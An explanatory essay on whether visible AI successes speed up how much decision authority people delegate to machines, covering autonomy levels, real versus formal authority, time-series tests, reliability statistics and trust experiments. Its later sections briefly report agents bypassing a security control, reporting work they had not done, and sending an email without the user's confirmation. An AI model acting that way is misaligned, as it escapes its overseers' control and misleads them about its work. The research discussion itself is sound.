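# Do visible AI successes speed up how much authority humans hand to machines?

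## What handing authority to a machine means, and how a jump would show in the data

Delegated authority is the set of decisions that a machine may carry out without a human approving each one first. A thermostat has a little, an airliner's autopilot has much more, and software agents built on large language models now have some over computer code, email and purchases. People extend this authority because the machine gets better or cheaper, or because the work becomes too fast for a person to follow. They may also extend it because they saw a machine do well. A visible success is a good result by a machine, such as intercepting a missile or driving for a year without a crash, that many people see, including people who could give the machine more authority. To find out whether such successes bring delegation forward, and whether the gain lasts, a researcher needs a definition of authority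 precise enough to measure it and a way to separate the effect of a success from growth that would have happened anyway.

An office spam filter's authority is what it may do with a message it classes as junk. It might only attach a warning label, or it might delete the message before anyone knows it arrived. This authority is separate from the filter's capability (how accurately it separates junk from real mail), the office's purchase of it, and its frequency of use, such as the four thousand messages it scans each day. If the office changes one setting so that the filter deletes junk instead of labelling it, the filter gains authority even though the software, the invoice and the daily load stay the same.

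*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also separates a software agent's autonomy from its capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can run alone on a simple, well-defined task. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of agent autonomy still rely on capability tests, so a rising score may mean that an agent has become more capable while its permissions stayed the same.

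### A ladder of authority

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation, running from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, added that a system can sit at different levels for different stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A radar display may automate nearly all of the gathering and none of the choosing. Delegated authority concerns the choosing and the carrying out, and for those four rungs are enough:

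1. Advice. The filter labels a message as probable junk and the owner decides what to do with it.
2. Approve-first. The filter proposes to delete twelve messages and waits for a yes.
3. Act-unless-stopped. The filter moves messages to a junk folder by itself, and the owner can pull them back for thirty days.
4. Action without supervision. The filter deletes messages on arrival and leaves nothing to review.

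Most real spam filters are on the third rung. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, puts them there only if people can override their decisions afterwards.

The largest change on the ladder comes between approve-first and act-unless-stopped, because if a distracted owner doesn't respond, the machine now acts instead of waiting. The Patriot air-defence missile has both kinds of firing mode. How much the right to stop a machine is worth then depends on the time available to use it, which can be thirty days for a junk folder or a few seconds for a missile.

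A whole product rarely fits a single level of authority. Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their "approver" signs off only on consequential actions and on obstacles the agent cannot get past, so an agent at that level does most of its work without approval. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats authority as specific to each action, so the same system may have permission to propose one thing, execute another and stop a third. A report that a firm "gave its agent autonomy" should therefore list the actions involved.

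### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that all look alike until somebody investigates. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability p and the subordinate with probability q, and each can raise that probability by working harder. An informed boss picks the project the boss likes best. An uninformed boss accepts the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − p)q, even though the boss could overrule every proposal.

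The same reasoning applies when the boss is a human reviewer and the subordinate is a machine. If the machine always has a proposal (q = 1) and the reviewer properly examines one case in twenty (p = 0.05), the machine in effect decides 95% of cases, although the reviewer formally decides all of them. A reviewer who approves every proposal without examining it (p = 0) still has the formal right to refuse, but removing the approval step would not change the outcomes.

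The model also gives one way a success could matter. Let B be the value of the reviewer's preferred outcome, and α the fraction of B that the machine's choice delivers on average. The benefit of a little more checking is then B(1 − αq), which shrinks as α or q rises. A success that improves the reviewer's opinion of the machine therefore weakens the reason to check it, and real authority passes to the machine without any change in the rules. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency have the same effect, and both are common where a machine produces proposals faster than people can read them.

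The model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project, once found, always leaves the boss better off than doing nothing, so the boss can sensibly accept it without reading it. This assumption doesn't transfer well from firms to machines, because a machine's mistake can leave the reviewer far worse off than doing nothing.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies this theory to AI decision support, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers give the final approval. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* says that approval is meaningful only if the reviewer can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and, in practice, override the recommendation. Otherwise, the reviewer may still be blamed for results they could not control.

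### What researchers can count

The most direct measure is the share of decisions that a machine carries out without approval. But this counts trivial and important decisions equally, so if an agent starts renaming ten thousand files a day, the share leaps even though nobody has trusted it with anything important. The measure is more useful if we group decisions by how much is at stake and how reversible they are, then track the share in each group separately.

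Time between human interventions is easier to log. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a version of this measure in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It times its coding agent from the start of work until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls this an imperfect proxy because a faster model finishes the same job sooner, which shortens the interval even if nobody has withdrawn authority, and a more ambitious assignment lengthens it.

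Approval rates are relevant to real authority, but a high rate can mean either that the proposals are good or that nobody is checking them. Planting errors and counting how many get caught can help distinguish the two. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Without the second figure, the 97% could have reflected careful review of mostly harmless requests.

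Written permissions are the best record of formal authority. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a proposal for tracking how far AI companies automate their own research, recommends listing what AI systems may do, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and how much human review each action needs. It also warns that practice may differ from the list, because managers grant exceptions easily or approve actions without much thought. Since a list changes only when somebody edits it, it will show jumps even if trust grew gradually over a year.

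Feng and colleagues suggest another test, in which an agent attempts a task alone and a standby user then adds help until the agent reaches a set standard. Measuring how much help the agent needs is useful for judging how much authority a user could sensibly grant, but people may grant far more or far less, and a history of delegation has to track what they actually grant. It is probably better to pair a formal measure, such as the agent's permissions, with a practical one, such as how carefully reviewers check its work. If reviewers spend less time on each approval and miss more planted errors while the permissions stay fixed, the agent has gained real authority without a change in the formal rules.

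### Four rival answers

If authority rises after a success, the rise could take one of three forms. In a step change, authority rises suddenly and stays above the earlier trend. In an acceleration, it grows faster from then on, without a jump. In a pull-forward, it jumps and then grows more slowly until it is at the level it would have reached anyway, so the success makes delegation happen sooner without changing how much is eventually delegated.

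The success may also have had no effect on delegation. Better capability may have produced both, as when a new model wins a contest in the same month that firms find it good enough to run unattended. Falling costs can do the same, and so can necessity, since an army under attack will both use its automatic defences more and give them more authority. Delegation can also lead to success. A machine usually needs some authority before it can succeed in the field, so places that delegate early will tend to have the early successes.

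Statisticians have close equivalents for most of these shapes. *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, a guide for evaluating health programmes, distinguishes a step change, a ramp (a change of slope) and a pulse (a brief change that then disappears). A pulse resembles a pull-forward, but a pulse in authority would require people to take some of it back, whereas in a pull-forward they only start adding to it more slowly.

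### The time-series test

An interrupted time series is a run of regular measurements with a known event in the middle. The analyst fits the trend before the event, extends it as an estimate of what would have happened without the event, and compares the later measurements with that extension. In its simplest form the equation is

y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D + e

The measure of authority is y, for instance the percentage of decisions made without approval, and t is time in months. The starting level is a, and b is the monthly growth before the success. The success happens at T, and D is 0 before T and 1 from T onwards. The jump is c, the change in monthly growth is d, and e is the variation the equation doesn't explain. A positive c means a step change if d is zero and a pull-forward if d is negative. An acceleration means a positive d with c at zero. If the success had no effect, c and d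 are both zero.

Suppose the share starts at 20% and grows by 1 percentage point a month, and the success comes in month 12. The table shows the share under each of the four answers. The jump is 6 points, the accelerated slope is 1.5 points a month, and the pull-forward is a 6-point jump followed by a slope of 0.5 points a month.

| Month | No effect | Step change | Acceleration | Pull-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
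| 11 | 31% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 12 | 32% | 38% | 32% | 38% |
| 18 | 38% | 44% | 41% | 41% |
| 24 | 44% | 50% | 50% | 44% |

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the four answers, however accurate the two readings are. Comparing month 11 with month 24 shows a 13-point rise even if the success had no effect. A pull-forward gives the same result, because its 6-point lead shrinks to nothing over twelve months, and the comparison misses that change. A 19-point rise fits both a step change and an acceleration, although by month 36 the step change would give 62% and the acceleration 68%. One extra reading does not necessarily help, because acceleration and pull-forward both stand at 41% at month 18.

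The last term needs (t − T) rather than t alone, because leaving out the event date T can greatly distort the estimated jump. The tutorial *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) originally printed the term with t alone, and a 2020 corrigendum restored the event date. With the uncorrected equation, the acceleration in the table would give a c of −6, which looks like a sudden loss of authority, and the pull-forward would give a jump of 12, twice the true one.

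The equation allows only one change of slope, so if the pull-forward's slope of 0.5 continued after month 24, authority would drop below the old trend. Describing a pull-forward correctly requires a second break, where growth returns to 1 point a month. The equation also uses straight lines for simplicity, but a share cannot pass 100%, and adoption often starts slowly, steepens and then flattens. If authority was already on the steepening part of such a curve, a line fitted to the first twelve months will run too low afterwards, and the analyst will find an acceleration that the success did not cause.

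Telling the answers apart first requires frequent data. Detecting a 6-point jump in a noisy series takes many readings before and after it, and because neighbouring months tend to be similar, 24 monthly readings carry less information than 24 independent ones. The tutorial's worked example uses 59 monthly counts of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, from before and after Italy banned smoking in public places on 10 January 2005. Its simplest model estimates that admissions fell by 11%.

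Analysts also need to fix the date of the event before they look at the outcome. This is easy for a smoking ban, but a machine's reputation may build over several results, and the relevant date is when the people who set its permissions heard of them. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise analysts to choose the expected shape of the effect in advance too, because anyone who tries several shapes on the same data and keeps the best will sometimes mistake random fluctuation for an effect.

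Frequent data and a firm date cannot rule out the hardest rival explanation, a better model released in the same month as the success, because that would also produce a clean jump in that month. The analyst therefore needs a comparison group. *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits* studied a reform that applied only to England, and used Scotland, which had a similar population and health system, as the comparison. The equivalent for machines would be organisations that had the same model at the same price, and the same need for it, but did not see the success. The analyst can then fit the equation to the difference between the two groups. *Are We in Control?* (Manca, Mackay and Lewsey, 2026) compared this approach with three others by simulation. If the exposed group jumps by 6 points and the comparison group by 4, the estimated effect of the success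 is 2 points.

Such groups are hard to find because news of a striking success travels, and if the comparison group has heard it, the estimate will be too low. Another kind of decision in the same organisation may be a better comparison, if the new model improved it just as much and the success had no bearing on it. Differences in timing could also help. If the same news reached different groups in different months, a jump caused by the news should follow each group's own date, whereas a jump caused by the model's release should appear in every group at once.

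## How much a single success should change the decision

Suppose an analyst has traced a jump in machines' authority to an AI success. To judge whether people overreacted, the analyst still needs a standard for how much that success should have changed their decision. A simple standard is to compare the expected gains from granting the authority with the expected losses.

Suppose a firm is deciding whether a software agent may pay invoices without a clerk's approval. Compared with keeping the clerk, each correct payment gains the firm G and each wrong one loses it L. If the agent gets a payment right with probability p, delegating that payment is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

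p > L/(G + L)

If a correct payment saves £1 of the clerk's time and a wrong one costs £19, the threshold for delegating is 19/20, or 95%. The threshold is lower if the clerk is worse at catching errors. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted commands. A clerk who caught errors at that rate would let most wrong payments through anyway, so delegating would add an expected loss of only about £2.58 per wrong payment, and the threshold would fall to 72%.

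### A smooth belief and a sudden decision

The firm has to estimate p from experience. Statisticians often describe such an estimate with a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the possible values of p. Its two parameters behave like counts of past successes and failures, and each new outcome adds one to the matching count. A firm that starts from Beta(9,1) is about as confident as if it had seen nine successes and one failure, and its average estimate of p is 9/10.

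| Correct payments in a row | Estimate of p | Expected value of delegating the next payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | −£1.00 |
| 1 | 90.9% | −£0.82 |
| 5 | 93.3% | −£0.33 |
| 9 | 94.7% | −£0.05 |
| 10 | 95.0% | £0.00 |
| 11 | 95.2% | +£0.05 |

Ten clean runs bring the firm to the threshold. The tenth raises its estimate by only a quarter of a percentage point, but around that point the right decision switches from approving every payment to requiring no approval at all. A large, sudden increase in the machine's authority can therefore be rational even after an unremarkable success. A firm that had seen only three payments would have been right to change nothing after the same success.

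With one failure on record, the firm needs 29 successes to reach 95%, because each failure cancels 19 successes when a wrong payment costs 19 times what a correct one gains. If the failure comes right after the first ten successes, the estimate drops to 90.5%, and the firm should take the authority back until it has seen 19 more successes. Experiments can test whether people adjust their beliefs by roughly these amounts, but the rule already gives a rough way to check firms, since a firm that extends authority after a good result and leaves it in place after a comparable bad one is not following the rule.

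Under this model, a success at another firm counts for at most one run. If a firm tries one payment a month, a rival's success brings the firm's decision forward by at most a month and doesn't change how much authority the firm eventually hands over.

A single success can justify a much larger change when the doubt was about whether the machine could do the job at all. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the machine always fails at the task or that it succeeds 96% of the time. The observer's estimate of the success rate is then 48%. One success rules out the first possibility and doubles the estimate to 96%, which is enough to delegate. The firm with the Beta(9,1) prior had no such doubt, so it learned little from each run.

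### What a clean record leaves open

A machine with failure rate f gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on f is the value at which that probability falls to 5%. After ten runs without a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A machine that fails a quarter of the time would get through about one in eighteen sets of ten runs without a failure. It takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to bring the bound below 1 in 1,000.

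The firm reached an estimate of 95% after ten runs only because it started out optimistic. Its initial belief counted as nine of the nineteen successes behind that estimate. If a wrong payment cost £999 instead of £19, the threshold would be 99.9%, and the same firm would need 990 runs without an error to reach it.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. Ten invoices from one supplier may amount to little more than one test. Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims. The bound further assumes a number of runs fixed in advance, and a test with several planned looks at the data needs a stricter standard.

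In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the same formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they are safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. If the cars were 20% safer than people, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles, or about five centuries for the same fleet. Injuries are about seventy times more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show with the same confidence that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

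Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has since driven nearly as far as the first of those distances. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports 271 million driverless miles and, by the company's estimate, 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The mileage alone doesn't pass Kalra and Paddock's test, which allows no deaths, and the headline rates on Waymo's safety page combine deaths with serious injuries. The evidence for that combined category is already strong, with 0.01 crashes per million miles through March 2026, compared to 0.23 for people driving in the same areas.

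Independent researchers could confirm the advantage in ordinary injury crashes much earlier. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. That figure excludes software faults, and the certification guidelines of the early 1990s set no numerical limit for them because no available method could show with enough confidence that a program met one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, think it unreasonable to exempt software from such requirements, but argue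 that testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion hours. They start with an observer who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another u hours without failing is t/(t + u), so the observer should give even odds that it will last another t hours. To give even odds on a billion hours without failure, the observer must first watch the program run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

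An observer with more background knowledge can reach high confidence sooner, but then most of the confidence comes from that knowledge. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who watches a program run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and concludes that it has an even chance of running a million hours without one, must have put that chance at about 46% before the test. They also consider mathematical proofs, the developer's history and experience with similar products, and find that combining these sources helps only modestly. Some faults are too rare for testing to find. In data they cite on several large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

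One response is to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such claims. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British nuclear guideline that bars assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. Plants that need more protection must have separate safety mechanisms.

### Why public wins prove even less

A public demonstration is seldom a fair sample of a machine's work, because the people who stage it choose what to show. The analysis so far has not accounted for this selection. Suppose a company makes five private attempts and publishes a video of one that worked. It will have a success to publish 97% of the time if the machine works half the time, and almost always if the machine works 95% of the time. The video is therefore almost no evidence of which machine viewers are watching. A success in a single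 attempt, announced beforehand and shown whatever the result, would favour the better machine by almost two to one.

Waymo's crash record is better evidence than a demonstration, because American regulators require operators to report every crash involving an injury or an inflated airbag. But a complete list of failures can still omit important details, such as the type of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a hazard. If the log records only that the monitor failed four times, an assessor cannot tell whether all four were missed hazards. The paper shows that even assessors who try to use such data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

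The conditions may also change. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets in cities with little snow, so it is weak evidence about freeways or a northern winter. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) argues that an assessor cannot assume that miles driven in autumn and winter represent spring and summer equally well. It proposes combining the old record with new evidence if the assessor has grounds to think the new conditions are no worse. However, Waymo (2026) reports that its results held up as it added airports and a new city, Atlanta, where its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles.

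By the time a success has persuaded people to extend a machine's authority, its developer may have replaced the software. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that using the old version's good record as a starting point for judging the new one can be too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new version is better.

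Suppose, for example, that the old program had an even chance of being perfect and an even chance of failing half the time. In the new version, the developers have changed only the bad case, reducing it to one failure in twenty. Ten clean runs would almost rule out the old bad case, leaving an expected failure rate of 0.05%. They are only weak evidence against the new bad case, because a program that fails one time in twenty gets through ten runs 60% of the time. After the same test, the new version's expected failure rate is 1.9%, nearly forty times higher, although it is never worse than the old program. The improvement has made the remaining faults harder to detect, and an assessor who reuses their beliefs about the old program will miss this.

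The worst-case failure rate rises sharply if the assessor is not completely certain that the new system is an improvement. If the old system failed once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse, Littlewood and colleagues' formula gives a worst-case expected failure rate of about 10% before testing, because nothing rules out that the remaining 10% of doubt is about a system that always fails. Assessors usually know more than that, but they have to supply the additional evidence.

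It is harder to tell when a new version begins with AI agents. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that changes to an agent's prompts, memory or tools can alter its behaviour while the underlying model stays the same. A firm could therefore extend an agent's authority based on last month's record without noticing that the system has changed.

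### When one success sets off a chain

People also look at what their peers have done. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that point the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks, and both may depend on how many have already joined. A manager might wait because early adopters will discover the problems, or because a mistake attracts less blame when everyone has made it.

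Ten managers are each deciding whether to let an agent pay invoices without approval. Each has a threshold, the number of other managers who must delegate before they will. The thresholds are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Nobody has a threshold of zero, so nobody delegates. Then the agent has a visible success, which convinces one manager to delegate whatever the others do.

| Manager convinced by the success | Thresholds of the other nine | Managers who end up delegating |
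|---|---|---|
| The one with threshold 1 | 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| One of the two with threshold 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |

In the top row, the chain stops at once because everyone else is waiting for at least two colleagues to delegate. In the bottom row, the manager with threshold 1 follows the first, the remaining manager with threshold 2 follows them both, and so on until all ten have delegated. Convincing any manager except the most willing one sets off the full chain. But the most willing manager is probably also the easiest to convince, which complicates forecasting.

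Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state the general condition in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. A chain reaches all N people only if, for every number k from 0 to N − 1, more than k people have thresholds of k or less. A gap at a higher threshold stops the chain later. For example, if the thresholds after the success were 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, four managers would delegate and the rest would wait for a fifth.

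Granovetter found similar jumps with less artificial thresholds. In a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around 25, a slight increase in their spread can raise the final number of participants from about six to nearly 100. The average threshold stays the same, so a survey of people's average willingness to trust a machine could miss the change. The size of a chain also doesn't show how persuasive the success was.

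In the model, people follow their thresholds exactly, so it is probably more fragile than real groups. Macy and Evtushenko let people occasionally act too early, hold back or drop out. A little of this randomness made a single gap in thresholds much less likely to stop a chain, and some groups started one even though nobody in them was willing to go first. A wave of delegation can therefore begin without a success prompting it, and an analyst may wrongly credit whichever success came just before.

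If ten managers delegate to a machine after one success, but nine of them only followed their colleagues, the evidence about the machine is still that one success, even though it may look like ten endorsements. The copying can also be gradual. If one manager joins each month, delegation will rise steadily after the success until everyone has joined, and an analyst with only the first few months of data could easily mistake that rise for a lasting acceleration.

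## What people do after watching a machine succeed or fail

The expected-value rule determines how much one result should change a decision. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured how much results actually influence people, mostly in sessions of about an hour. In many of these experiments, participants rate how much they trust a machine. Fewer experiments record whether participants let the machine decide, which is closer to delegating authority and doesn't always match the trust ratings.

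### Why a failure costs more than a success earns

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), Yang, Schemanske and Searle gave 75 adults a memory test with an automated aid. Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and picked the one they recognised. The aid then recommended one of the two, and they made a final choice. After learning whether that choice was right, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

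| Participant's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In otherwise identical trials, a failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it (4.2 points versus 1.6, and 3.7 versus 1.2). A success raised trust more when the participant had first chosen wrongly (1.9 points versus 1.2). If this holds elsewhere, trust in machines will grow most on tasks that people find hard to do themselves.

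Trust ratings that fall three times as far after a failure as they rise after a success need not reflect a prejudice against machines. A Beta estimate that averages 75% changes in the same proportion, because a failure is more surprising than a success. The comparison is loose, since a trust rating isn't a probability, but for an aid that is right 70% to 90% of the time, a threefold difference isn't evidence of overreaction.

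Trust can still grow when a failure lowers it more than a success raises it. If the drop is three times the gain, trust rises overall whenever the machine succeeds more than three times in four. The ratings after the last trial are consistent with this, averaging 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

The timing of a failure matters too. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images each, labelled by an AI classifier that raised at most one false alarm. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. The differences were statistically significant only in the military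 setting, and some participants forgave an early error after a run of correct labels.

### Choosing the machine or refusing it

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to tie their pay to the forecasts of either an algorithm or a human. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. The paper's explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

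This is harder to excuse than the asymmetry in the memory test, because the participants gave up money by choosing the worse forecaster. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research suggesting that people do this because they start out expecting too much accuracy and doubt that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes. Someone who expected near-perfection does learn a lot from one error. If this explanation is right, a public win could even reduce delegation when the audience sees the machine's mistakes, though an edited video that left them out would not carry that risk.

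Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) narrowed the result in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In three further studies with paid forecasting tasks, they found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Part of the resistance, then, is to giving up the final decision. People might accept a machine that acts unless stopped for the same reason, even if no one ever stops it.

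Aversion is also far from universal. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes attitudes that vary with context and include the opposite, algorithm appreciation. Some figures for aversion measure something broader. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts every failure to follow correct algorithmic advice as aversion, which will include people who trusted their own judgement. It reports aversion rates of 45.1% for members of the American public and 44.4% for a sample from the military academy at West Point.

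The largest set of actual delegation decisions comes from *Enhancing AI Use*, an experiment in which participants worked through 100 images each and could hand any of them to an AI. The paper's linear model, fitted to 56,000 decisions, gives these rates:

| What participants saw | Share of images delegated |
|---|---|
| Neither the AI's certainty nor its results | 19.5% |
| The AI's result after each decision | 17.5% |
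| The AI's certainty before each decision | 25.0% |
| Both | 29.2% |

The drop from 19.5% to 17.5% is small, and the evidence for it becomes marginal once the analysis accounts for each person making many decisions. The contrast with the last row is more useful because it suggests that seeing results discouraged delegation when participants couldn't tell which images the AI would get wrong, and encouraged it when they could. People may avoid a machine after an error partly because they can't predict the next one.

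In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tracked both people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy and their decisions to delegate to it. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. In the experiment, 240 American adults did ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. A simulated AI was right in 30% of the grammar rounds, 60% of the travel rounds and 90% of the picture rounds. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

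Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required given how firmly each person had held the initial belief. This is evidence that people don't generally overreact to a single result.

Beliefs about the AI carried over between tasks. Participants who finished one task with an estimate of its accuracy 10 points higher started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality, which seems too strict, since the same system did all three tasks and a system that is good at one thing is often good at another. Some of the correlation could come from generally trusting people, who give high estimates in every task. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because the AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted the starting estimate in the next when the analysis left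 out participants' own beliefs.

A 10-point higher estimate of the AI's ability raised the odds that a participant would let it answer by just under a fifth. Only part of a higher estimate carries over to another task, so a 10-point gain in one task would raise the odds of delegating in the next by only about 5%. An AI that impresses people as an editor would therefore gain a little authority over their travel plans, and a single good result would add even less.

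### When luck looks like competence

People often judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result depended on chance. Baron and Hershey called this outcome bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a physician performs a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision more favorably if the patient survived than if the patient died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions.

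Yang and colleagues found the same bias in how much people trusted a memory aid. When the participant had chosen correctly and the aid then recommended the wrong picture, trust fell by 3.7 points if the participant ignored the aid and by 5.0 if the participant followed it, although the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. When the aid's recommendation was correct, the final result made no significant difference to trust.

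People will probably lose less trust in an accounting agent that pays the wrong supplier if the supplier returns the money, even though the refund isn't evidence of the agent's reliability. Under approve-first, a reviewer who catches the mistake has the same effect. The better the reviewer, the less harm the agent's errors do and the more forgivable they seem. A firm could then remove the reviewer because of the agent's good record, which the reviewer helped produce.

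In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley studied near misses, events that would have ended badly but for luck. In one experiment, people assessed the manager of a spacecraft mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. They judged the lucky manager much like the successful one. In another, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a forecast storm. Those who knew of earlier near misses chose to drive more often and perceived less danger, although the odds of damage were the same.

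Neither experiment involved AI. But if people treat machines similarly, they will record some near misses as successes, and an organisation may give a machine more authority after an event that should have made the organisation more cautious.

### What users of AI agents say they would allow

Software agents can now send messages and change files, so their users face choices about authority that users of a memory aid do not. So far, the experiments have mostly recorded what people say they would permit.

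In *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten people organised a seminar series on two consecutive days with an agent that plans, drafts and sends emails. AI models simulated the invited speakers. On a seven-point scale, participants' comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8. Their comfort with letting it also send them without confirmation rose from about 3 to 4.3, still below the starting level for drafting. Comfort with unconfirmed sending hardly changed for emails asking a speaker to clarify something.

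The study had no comparison group, and the researchers recruited participants partly through personal contacts. In three real deployments, two organisers used the agent for between 4 and 12 days and kept the right to approve every action before it was taken, so the agent's formal authority did not grow, however comfortable they felt.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. After each task the students rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for writing to a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for finding a file, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. Trust averaged 3.10 for the email and at least 3.80 for each of the other tasks.

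OpenClaw sent the email without showing it first. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as a risk, including some who thought the email was good and at least one who had told the agent to send it. The paper calls this delegation regret. The competent result made these students want the agent to have less authority over email.

Pochampally and colleagues think the students objected because an email reaches another person and cannot be unsent. That is plausible, but only one task had both features, and it also had the lowest success rating, so the students may have been reacting partly to the quality of the work. The study still complements the one by Biswas and colleagues. People may carry a good impression of an agent's competence from one task to another but still decide action by action what to permit.

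In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to read short accounts of an agent going wrong, for instance by bypassing a security control or reporting work it hadn't done. They collected 365 assessments across 23 kinds of failure. People who had experienced a failure themselves rated it less serious than people who only found it plausible did. They were also more willing to delegate again, by 0.87 points on a five-point scale.

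Perhaps experience teaches people that they can cope with such failures. But the researchers recruited frequent users of agents, so the sample excluded anyone who had stopped using them after a failure. The remedies people proposed are more informative. Those who had only imagined a failure were more inclined to restrict the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned towards clearer instructions or more checking. If people act as they say, those who have experienced a failure mostly respond without taking authority back from the agent.

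### More trust and less control

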